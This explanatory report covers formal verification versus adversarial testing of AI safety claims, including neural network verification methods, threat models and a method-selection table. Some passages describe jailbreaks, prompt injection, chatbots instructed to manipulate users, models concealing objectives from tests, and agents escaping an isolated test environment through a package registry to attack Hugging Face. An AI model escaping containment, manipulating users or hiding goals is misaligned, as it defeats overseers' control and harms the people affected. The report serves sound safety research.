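# Which AI safety properties can be proved in advance and which must be tested against an adversary

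## Proof, testing and adversaries: the basic ideas

AI developers often claim that a system will never do a particular harmful thing. One way to support such a claim is to prove it, by analysing the system before it runs and showing that the behaviour cannot occur. Another is adversarial testing, in which people or programs try hard to cause the behaviour. Proof came into computing from mathematics, adversarial testing came from computer security, and neither works for every claim.

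Suppose an assistant consists of a large language model (a neural network that generates text) and ordinary software that carries out the model's requests, such as opening a web page. Its developer claims that "it never connects to an address off this list" and that "no determined user can get dangerous instructions from it". Both claims cover every input the assistant could receive. An engineer can check the claim about addresses by reading the code that opens connections and working out whether any request can get past the comparison with the list. If all connections go through that code, the engineer doesn't need to examine anything else, including what the model's text means.

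There is no such inventory for the claim about dangerous instructions. An engineer could in principle list every message a user might send, because a model accepts only a limited amount of text at a time. But nobody has a rule that sorts every possible reply into dangerous and harmless. Whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous depends on what the reader already knows and what the same user got from the model earlier. The word "determined" also doesn't specify how long the user keeps trying, or with what tools.

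### Properties, specifications and verifiers

A property is a precise statement about a system's behaviour that is either true or false. "The assistant is safe" is too vague to be a property, but "the assistant connects only to addresses on this list" is one once the list exists. A specification is the formal text of a property, including the inputs and conditions it covers.

For neural networks the standard example is robustness: an image classifier should give the same label to a picture and to every slightly altered copy of it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the specification as

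∀x ∈ D, f(x) ≥ 0, where D = {x : ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε}.

Here x\* is the original picture, D is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it, and f(x) gives the original label's score minus the score of each other label. The symbol ∀ means "for every". Two expressions define which inputs are covered and what must be true of each.

Static verification proves that a system has a property by analysing its code, its weights (the numbers a network learns in training) or its design. It covers every case in the specification without running them one by one. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every property in its class, given enough time.

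It is easy to make a verifier sound or complete if it doesn't have to be both. A verifier that answers "unknown" to everything is sound because it never certifies a false property. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it answers "true" for every true property, and they point out that a search for counterexamples can meet this standard by answering "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search will also answer "true" for some false properties, so a "true" answer doesn't prove that the property holds.

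The same mistake can make an analysis unsound or incomplete, depending on what the analysis is for. Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* gives the example of an analyser that wrongly reports a piece of code as dead, meaning that it can never run. In a tool that checks programming style, this is a false alarm, and the tool is incomplete. In a compiler that deletes dead code, it makes the analysis unsound, because the compiler removes code that the program needs. A safety verifier is meant to establish that there are no violations, so it is unsound if it misses one. Meyer thinks engineers who can't have both properties should generally give up completeness, though he adds that users soon abandon a tool with many false alarms.

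### Adversaries and threat models

Evaluating the claim about a determined user requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the adversary wants, knows, can do and can spend. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker's knowledge of the model and access to it matter a great deal in practice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change in the input will affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs. At the second level, this attacker sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, and at the third, only the final text. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power at every level because they want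 to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break it.

The two main attacks on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets around the developer's restrictions, for example to obtain dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, third-party content, such as a web page the assistant reads, diverts the model from its user's task. A list of permitted addresses limits where such a page can make the assistant send private data.

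An adaptive adversary knows the defence and chooses the attack in response to it. Adversarial modelling represents the opponent's choices explicitly, either as a game to be analysed or as a search for attacks. Red teaming is a search of this kind, in which people or programs try to make a system violate a property. For instance, Nasr and colleagues ran an online red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of target behaviours, on which the attack achieves its goal.

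Much of this literature uses the word "static" in a sense unrelated to static verification. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a "static attack set" is a fixed list of known injections. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), "static attacks" are templates that do not observe the deployed defence. A less confusing name is "fixed attack set", meaning a list of known attacks that testers reuse unchanged. Passing a "static" evaluation of this kind is a test result, not a proof. The test is often weak, since adaptive attacks have broken many defences that had near-perfect scores on such lists.

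### One counterexample, any number of passed tests

A single connection to a forbidden address refutes the claim about addresses, but a thousand connections to permitted addresses do not prove it, because the next could be to a forbidden one. The same holds for any claim about all cases.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) showed that more testing is a hopeless way to close the gap. His university had installed a machine with circuitry for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could tell beforehand which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. Anyone who treats the multiplier as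 a black box can only test samples, so a convincing demonstration has to take its internal structure into account. In an August 1969 working paper, *Structured programming*, he had already drawn the consequence for software that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

An adversary makes the sampling problem worse by looking for the inputs that the testers missed. Users of the multiplier were not trying to hit a fault when they chose their numbers.

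Logicians have names for the two sides of this asymmetry, and Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, a preprint of November 2026, apply them to the security of systems that contain AI agents. A Σ1 statement ("sigma-one") has the form "some w passes this check", where the check is one that a program always finishes. A Π1 statement ("pi-one") has the form "every w passes this check". Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has produced a violation. Anyone can find out whether this holds by running P for s steps and looking. With ∃ for "there is" and ¬ for "not", the two claims about P are

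P is unsafe: ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s)

P is safe: ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

The attacker wants to prove the Σ1 statement that an exploit exists, and one working exploit, which logicians call a witness, is enough. The defender wants to prove the Π1 statement that no exploit exists, and no run of the program can serve as a witness for that. If a search has found no exploit so far, the defender can't tell from that result whether none exists or the search hasn't reached it yet.

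The claim about addresses already fits this scheme, but the claim about dangerous instructions fits only with a procedure for deciding whether a reply contains them. A developer can use another model to classify replies, but the claim is then about that model's classifications, and a dangerous reply that the model classifies as safe no longer counts as a violation.

A list of passed tests does amount to a proof when it is known to be complete. A deterministic function that takes a single byte has 256 possible inputs, and an engineer can run them all. Kang and Kim take up the objection that every real computer is finite in this way: with n bits of memory it has at most 2^n states, so in principle a defender could check each one. They reply that real machines have billions of bits, which puts the check as far out of reach as an infinite one. (For idealised machines with unlimited memory there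 is a further obstacle, undecidability: no single method sorts all programs correctly into safe and unsafe.)

Kang and Kim's definition of assurance is more debatable. It has no degrees, because a statement either has a derivation or lacks one. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, one output filter leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. On Kang and Kim's definition, that record gives no more assurance about the next attack than ten failed attacks would. Most engineers would rightly treat the two records differently, because a long record against a capable attacker is some evidence, even though no record, however long, is a proof.

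### How a finite proof covers unlimited cases

A proof must cover untested cases without running them. It usually does this with an invariant, a statement about the program's state that stays true throughout the run. Kang and Kim give three conditions: the invariant holds when the program starts, no step makes it false, and no violation can occur while it holds. Each condition concerns a single state or a single step, so a person or a checking program can establish it from the code.

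Suppose that the assistant can make payments, and only through these three lines:

```
spent = 0
for each payment request of amount a:
    if spent + a <= 100: pay(a); spent = spent + a
```

The property is that the total paid never exceeds 100 euros. A suitable invariant is "`spent` equals the total paid so far, and that total is at most 100". At the start, the assistant has paid nothing and `spent` is 0, so the invariant holds. Suppose it also holds at the start of some pass through the loop. If the test fails, nothing changes. If the test succeeds, the total paid and `spent` both rise by a, and the test ensures that the new value is at most 100. Either way, the invariant holds at the end of the pass.

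It is therefore true after one request, then after two, and so on. The argument has only two cases, but it covers sequences of requests of any length. This is mathematical induction, the only pattern of reasoning Dijkstra knew of that could be used for loops.

The proof assumes that only one copy of this code runs at a time. If two copies ran at once, both could pass the test before either updated `spent`, and the assistant could overspend. This assumption is part of the proof's trusted base, which is everything a proof relies on without proving it: the checker, the specification, the hardware, and the match between the model analysed and the system deployed.

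### Proofs that cover adaptive adversaries

Proof can also work for systems with opponents, as the payment loop shows. An attacker might control the language model completely and pick each amount after seeing which earlier requests went through. This knowledge only lets the attacker choose one sequence of amounts over another, and the proof holds for every sequence. Adapting to the defence helps only if the attacker can reach a case the proof doesn't cover.

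Cryptography is the model case. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, starts from the fact that the adversary acts after the designer has finished, and will try attacks that the designer did not envision. He thinks it makes little sense to assume anything about the adversary's strategy. The only assumptions he accepts concern its computational abilities. A typical security theorem then has this form:

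for every adversary A that runs in polynomial time, Pr[A breaks the scheme] ≤ μ(n).

Here n is the security parameter, such as the key length. "Polynomial time" means that A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The bound μ(n) is negligible, meaning that for every polynomial p it is below 1/p(n) once n is large enough, so repeating the attack a feasible number of times still almost never succeeds. The quantifier over A includes algorithms that nobody has invented yet and those that choose each query based on earlier answers.

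Nobody can inspect all those algorithms either, so cryptographers argue by reduction. They suppose that some algorithm A breaks the scheme and show how to use A to build a program that solves a problem widely believed to be infeasible, such as factoring very large integers. If the problem really is infeasible, no such A exists. But that infeasibility is an assumption. Goldreich stresses that almost all of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and that no one has proved that they exist. The reduction replaces a new and doubtful assumption with an old one that many people have studied.

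A limit on computing power protects much less against someone trying to jailbreak a language model, because rephrasing a request takes hardly any computation. Some defences make attacks require far more computation, but Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

Even in cryptography, a theorem covers only what the adversary can do inside the model. Researchers had proved security properties of the handshake that devices use to agree on keys in WPA2, a protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks. In 2017 the KRACK attacks tricked devices into reinstalling a key already in use, without violating any of the proved properties. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger later built the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks and used it to argue that the patched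 protocol meets its claimed guarantees.

The assistant's list of addresses has the same weakness, because a proof about the code that checks the list covers only the connections that pass through that code. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI research model left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through the package registry. The environment's testers had treated the registry as a channel for fetching software, but the agents could also make it send requests of its own. Kang and Kim observe that a proof that the environment was safe as its testers modelled it would have been valid, and that the agents would still have escaped.

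## How to decide which method a claim needs

A developer with a safety claim can try to prove it, measure how often it fails, or attack it. To choose, the developer rewrites the claim in a fixed form, answers five questions about it, and matches the answers to a method. No published work sets out these five questions together. The reasons for them come from the sources named below, but the order of the questions and the five outcomes are new to this report.

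Two claims will serve as examples. The first is that changing each pixel of an image by at most 2% never changes the label an image classifier gives it. The second is that a chatbot does not manipulate users.

### Step 1: Rewrite the claim

A claim takes the fixed form "for every behaviour in set X, system S never does B, assuming A". X is the set of cases covered, including everything the adversary may do. S is the exact version of the system, B is the forbidden event, and A is the set of assumptions in the trusted base.

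For the classifier, S is the network with its weights, and B is the event that two pictures differing by at most 2% in every pixel get different labels. A "behaviour" here is a pair of runs, because a single run can't show whether the label has changed. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) treats robustness this way and checks it by joining two copies of the network and comparing their outputs.

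X, the set of pictures the claim covers, is hard to specify because the ordinary wording doesn't say which pictures it includes. If X contains every possible picture, the claim is false for any classifier that uses more than one label. For example, a picture labelled "cat" can be changed into one labelled "dog" in 50 equal steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no step changes any pixel by more than 0.02, but the label must change at some step.

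The developer therefore has to narrow X. One option is to cover only the altered copies of particular pictures, as the earlier robustness specification does. Researchers call this local robustness. Athavale and colleagues keep all pictures but count a pair only if the network is confident about at least one of the two:

∀x, x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

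Here conf(f(x)) is the highest probability the network gives any label, and κ is a threshold. A good network should have low confidence in any label for a blend of cat and dog, so such blends no longer refute the claim.

For the chatbot, B is the hard part to define. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can weigh. It also separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome, so B could be either a reply that uses a manipulative technique or a user believing or doing something against their own interests because of one. X would contain every conversation with every user, and S would include the operator's instructions to the model.

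### Step 2: Ask five questions

1. Does the system's formal state show whether B has happened, or does someone have to interpret meaning or effects on people?
2. Can the developer write down everything the adversary may do?
3. Can anyone change the system after the check?
4. Is a proof feasible at this size?
5. Can the adversary reach the assumptions in A?

The question about B comes first because a verifier works only with formal text, so it can't prove anything about B unless someone can define B formally. This is easy for the classifier, since a program can compare two labels, but it can't be done for the chatbot. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) call a property "boundary-enforceable" if engineers can state it in terms of the actions a system emits and its recorded state, without interpreting what its text means. They list non-manipulation among the properties that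 fall outside this class.

The claim about dangerous instructions has the same problem. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that a specification of harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world. A developer could instead require the AI never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

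Effects on people are even further removed from the system's state. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to promote one option, while others read cards that favoured one option. In 22 of 24 comparisons, results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. The materials varied somewhat between countries, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the model's state doesn't determine which readers a given reply will sway.

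Sometimes a developer can avoid this problem by specifying the whole system instead of one component. Nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so a car's pedestrian detector has no formal definition of correctness. But an engineer can specify that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach when a component's correct behavior is hard to define. It doesn't help with manipulation, because the whole system then includes the user, and B still concerns the user's reasoning.

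Next, the developer defines the adversary's options, because "for every" has to refer to a definite set. As in cryptography, the developer states the adversary's limits, not its strategies. For the classifier, one inequality defines all the altered pictures within 2%. For the chatbot, "any text that fits into the model's input" is just as definite, but it leaves open who writes the operator's instructions. Those instructions made a large difference in the public policy studies, where Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to check replies for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. The judge found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for such techniques, and in 8.8% when the instructions only gave the model a hidden goal.

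A proof or test result applies to one version of a system. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that verification must be repeated when the model changes. The classifier's developer can freeze the weights and confirm before each use that they are the ones analysed, but a chatbot's provider may retrain the model, edit its instructions or add tools. If the adversary can make such changes, for example by retraining a model whose weights are public, then X must include every version the adversary could produce. Another option is to prove a property of a part that stays fixed. Moon and Varshney's proof concerns the software that carries out a model's actions. It allows the model to choose any action the software accepts, so it still holds when someone replaces the model.

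It makes sense to ask whether a proof is feasible only after settling what has to be proved, since the effort required depends on that. Dolcetti and colleagues report that the benchmarks in a competition for neural network verifiers have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. Even simple analyses can take from seconds to days.

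The exact wording of a claim also affects how much work a proof takes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a tool that verified robustness for small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. The tool had to split the problem 2,838 times when the property covered only classifications with at least 99% confidence, and 168,798 times when the threshold was 60%. A proof of the pixel claim is therefore realistic for a small classifier. For the most capable models, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about behaviour.

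The last question is about A. Kang and Kim point out that mathematicians also rely on a checker, definitions and the consistency of the underlying theory, and don't re-examine them for each theorem. Developers can't take for granted that the analysed model matches the deployed system, because an adversary can test that match directly.

Suppose the classifier reads road signs, and A includes the assumption that an attacker can change the digital picture by at most 2%. Someone who puts tape on a sign can exceed that limit. The developer must then either protect the assumption by other means, or drop it, add the taped signs to X, and go through the questions again.

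### Step 3: Match the answers to a method

| Answers | Method | What the developer can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| The state shows B, X covers everything the adversary can do, the system is fixed, a proof is feasible, and A is out of reach | Prove it outright | S never does B, given A |
| The same, except that the adversary must stay within a stated limit | Prove it for a bounded adversary | S never does B while the adversary stays within the limit |
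| B has no formal definition or the model is too large, but the harm requires an action that ordinary software controls | Prove a substitute about the surrounding software | The software never allows that action |
| No proof is available, and inputs come from a fixed distribution that no adversary chooses | Bound the frequency | B happens in at most a stated share of cases, with stated confidence |
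| No proof is available, and an adversary chooses the inputs | Search for attacks and report the effort | Testers with stated access, time and money found these violations, or none |

The 100-euro payment limit can be proved outright, because it holds for every sequence of requests. The pixel claim can be proved for a bounded adversary if the network is small and the developer has narrowed X. For a large network, the developer can estimate how often random 2% changes alter the label. That estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who picks the worst change, so the developer has to search for attacks in that case.

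The manipulation claim cannot be proved as worded. If the concern is ordinary use, the developer can sample typical conversations and bound how often a judge finds manipulation in them. If the concern is an operator who wants the chatbot to manipulate people, the developer can only search for instructions that make it do so.

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) divides the field much as the table does, into worst-case guarantees, probabilistic properties, testing, and runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the deployed system. But the table splits worst-case guarantees in two because an attacker will try to exceed any limit that a proof depends on.

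Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, sort claims by whether behavioural tests are enough to support them. They think these tests can show that a model has a capability and can bound its bias and robustness. They don't think tests can show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. Even a long search for attacks is weak evidence for such claims, and they want evidence from inside the model too. They overestimate how well behavioural tests can bound robustness against an adaptive adversary.

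### What a rewording gives up

Changing a few words can move a claim to a different row of the table. For example, "the assistant never moves a user's money unless the user confirms it on a screen that the model cannot alter" is a claim about ordinary software, and an engineer may well be able to prove it. But it leaves out nearly everything the manipulation claim covered, because a manipulated user will confirm the payment.

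Such substitutes are more useful when the harm is an action. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists several properties that could be formally verified: an agent operates only within approved systems, access controls determine what a process can read or write, and limits on sending data out hold reliably. It argues that securing even the parts of a system that engineers can define formally removes many of the ways an agent could exploit it. This argument is convincing for data theft, which requires a way to send data out, but less so for manipulation, because an agent can manipulate someone through a reply they read.

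The claim can also be reworded as "fewer than 1% of replies in typical conversations contain any of eight listed techniques, according to a judge model", which lets the developer bound a frequency. This version leaves out other techniques, the judge's mistakes and users who aren't typical, and it is only loosely connected to actual harm. In the public policy studies, instructions to use manipulative techniques more than tripled their frequency, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how often participants changed their beliefs. Their measure of belief change also includes the effects of honest persuasion, so it doesn't isolate manipulation.

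Suppose we want to show that an event B never happens, but can only prove this for a substitute event, B′. The proof also rules out B if every case of B is a case of B′. Dalrymple and colleagues call such conditions conservative, meaning that they are sufficient for safety but not necessary. They make the system less useful, because it must also avoid harmless cases of B′. For example, sending a private file to an outsider over the network requires connecting to an address the outsider can read from. A list of permitted addresses prevents this if no listed address belongs to an outsider or passes data on to one, but it also blocks many useful websites.

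If B′ leaves out some cases of B, it is only a proxy, and a proof about B′ will miss those cases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a system is optimised against the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a chatbot trained to avoid eight manipulative techniques may use a ninth.

The pixel claim is itself a proxy for what people want, which is a classifier that ignores changes that make no difference to what a picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed how this proxy can fail in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a certificate guaranteeing that, for 87% of test images, it would give the correct original label after any change of up to 40% of the full range in each pixel. They then altered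 images within this limit, trying to turn each digit into one that people would read differently. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. Where the certificate applied, it correctly guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original label, even when the digit had changed.

A 2% limit makes this much less likely, but it excludes harmless changes such as brightening the whole picture by 3%. A better measure of distance is hard to find. Suppose some measure always put two pictures of the same thing closer together than two pictures of different things. You could then classify any new picture correctly with just one labelled example of each thing, by copying the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

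A claim restricted to confident classifications is true but guarantees nothing if no input reaches the confidence threshold, a risk that *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* acknowledges. The tool's results also include a weaker version of the property, which covers a pair of pictures only if the network is confident about both. An attacker can then change a confident "stop sign" into a "speed limit" without violating the property, as long as the network's confidence in the second label is below the threshold.

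### Comparing the strength of guarantees

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the adversarial scenarios they cover. An empirical guarantee covers inputs that someone has tested, a distributional guarantee covers a stated distribution of inputs, and a universal guarantee covers every value in a defined set. If 𝒮(γ) is the set of scenarios about which guarantee γ makes a claim, and ⊆ means "is contained in", then

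𝒮(empirical) ⊆ 𝒮(distributional) ⊆ 𝒮(universal).

They put red teaming at the empirical level and alignment training, which tries to give a model the intended behaviour, at the distributional level at most. They classify their own proof about the software around a model as universal.

This ordering works when all the guarantees concern the same property and the same description of the system, but it can mislead otherwise. Moon and Varshney's universal guarantee covers every action the software's interface allows, on the assumption that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. A red team attacking the deployed system can look for other ways, such as a flaw in the operating system, so its empirical result may cover scenarios the universal guarantee leaves out. Moon and Varshney accept this limit and recommend isolating the agent's process as well.

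They also say that no method acting on the AI itself can give a universal guarantee. This is true of the methods they list, which are mostly for language models. But a robustness proof for a small image classifier is about the network itself and covers every picture altered within the set limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate the verifier and the specification on separate scales, which avoids confusing how well a result is established with what it is about. The verifier scale runs from 0 to 10, with improvised tests at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. A formal proof counts as level 9 because it shows that this probability is zero, relative to the model of the world. The specification scale runs from 0 to 7, with hand-written specifications of limited properties at level 3 and a complete account of everything people might want at level 7.

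A proof of the pixel claim would score 9 for the verifier and 3 for the specification. A test that uses a judge model to detect manipulation in a standard set of conversations would score about 2 on both, because the definition of manipulation is in ordinary language and a black-box model interprets it. The proof establishes its result much more firmly, but its specification is only slightly closer to what people want from a safe system.

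## Proving a property of a neural network

A proof about a neural network starts from a query, which consists of the network and a specification. The specification contains a set of inputs, which Dolcetti and colleagues call the precondition, and a condition on the outputs, which they call the postcondition.

A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies the precondition but makes the network violate the postcondition. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved the property. If it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide, it returns "unknown". Many tools print "sat" when they find a counterexample and "unsat" when they prove the property.

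### A network small enough to verify by hand

Most networks that researchers verify are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active when z is positive, so it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, so it outputs 0.

Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

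h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose that x1 and x2 can each take any value from −1 to 1, and that the claim is y ≤ 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity separately. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This interval bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because the method doesn't account for x2 pushing the two sums in opposite directions. h1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1.

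A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. ReLU isn't a straight line, but a straight line can bound it from above. For z between −2 and 2,

ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1.

This line meets ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. Putting the bound into the formula for y gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

Now x2 cancels out, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. Computing bounds layer by layer in this way is called bound propagation. A verifier that stopped here would still have to return "unknown", although the claim is true. The bound is too loose because of the gap between the line and ReLU, which is widest at z = 0, where the line gives 1 and ReLU gives 0.

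To close the gap, the verifier can split the problem according to which units are active. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 is exactly 0, and only h2 needs the line:

y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.

That settles the claim for this half of the inputs. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 is exactly x1 + x2, and

y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

This is still too weak, so the verifier splits again, on h2. If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then y = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2. The three cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2 and the claim holds. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives y = 2, so 2 is the true maximum.

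These steps use exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques cannot certify that the software running a network has no faults.

### Branch and bound

The procedure above is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too weak, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. It stops when it has proved the property in every case or found a counterexample. Most tools also search for a counterexample first, because finding one makes the proof attempt unnecessary. A common search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the input to bring the output closer to a violation while keeping the input inside the permitted set.

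The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2025 and 2026 verification competitions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The α and β stand for numbers that the tool adjusts to tighten its bounds.

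The claim that y ≥ −0.5 is true because y is never negative. To prove it, a verifier needs a line below ReLU, and any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 will do. With α = 1 for both units, the bound is y ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. With α = 1/2 it is y ≥ x1, which can be as low as −1. With α = 0 it is y ≥ 0, which proves the claim. All three bounds are correct, so a poor choice of α can make a proof fail but can't prove a false claim. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient ascent, which is closely related to the method used to train networks, and it can run many of these calculations at once on a graphics processor.

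The other letter helps after a split. In the case where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, h1 equals x1 + x2 and h2 is at least 0, so y ≥ x1 + x2. A verifier that minimised this over all the inputs would get −2, because it would forget that this case excludes negative values of x1 + x2. The remedy is to subtract β·(x1 + x2) for some β ≥ 0. In this case the subtracted amount is never negative, so the bound stays correct:

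y ≥ (1 − β)·(x1 + x2).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0 for every input, so the claim follows. Using β lets the tool include the condition that defines the case in the bound and still compute the bound quickly.

Verifiers can split the inputs instead of the units, for example by treating x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0 separately. This suits networks with few inputs. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLU units of larger ones.

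Results from the 2026 competition show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation with adjustable slopes, but never splits. On a set of 186 queries about aircraft collision avoidance, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved 139.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2^n of them. With 300 units, that is about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid checking most of these cases individually. A unit whose sum can't change sign anywhere in the input set needs no split, and a good bound can settle a large group of cases together. But no known method avoids exponential growth for every network.

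Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a given ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly, and here a counterexample is that evidence. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let the inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU unit can then check the clause:

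ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The unit outputs 0 if at least one of the clause's three parts is true, and 1 if all are false. If the network outputs 1 minus the sum of these units, its output therefore reaches 1 exactly when every clause is satisfied.

The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. To rule these out, two more units for each input x compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the query requires the sum of these values over all inputs to be at most 0, some input meets both requirements exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

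This applies to the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Kaulen and colleagues describe 100 queries built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved all 100.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The classic test case for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Each of its five outputs is the score for one piece of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

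Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that "clear of conflict" not get the lowest score if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Its precondition gives a range for each of the five inputs, so the property covers a whole region of flight situations. It is therefore much closer to a real safety requirement than a property about images close to a single picture.

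Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original analyses took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 and 2026 competitions, each query had a limit of 116 seconds, and in both years three tools solved all 186. They proved that the property holds in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the networks used as the standard example of verification violate about a quarter of their specifications.

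A proof of one of these properties doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft respond and on what the network advises a few seconds later. Proving that they will stay apart requires closed-loop verification, in which a verifier combines the network with a model of the aircraft's motion and follows both over time. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, supports this for tasks such as keeping a car at a safe distance. The result also depends on how well the model describes the real vehicle.

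### What the competitions measure

The verification competition has taken place every year since 2020. Research groups propose benchmarks, which are sets of related queries, and the teams vote on them. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it and the extended track if it gets fewer votes.

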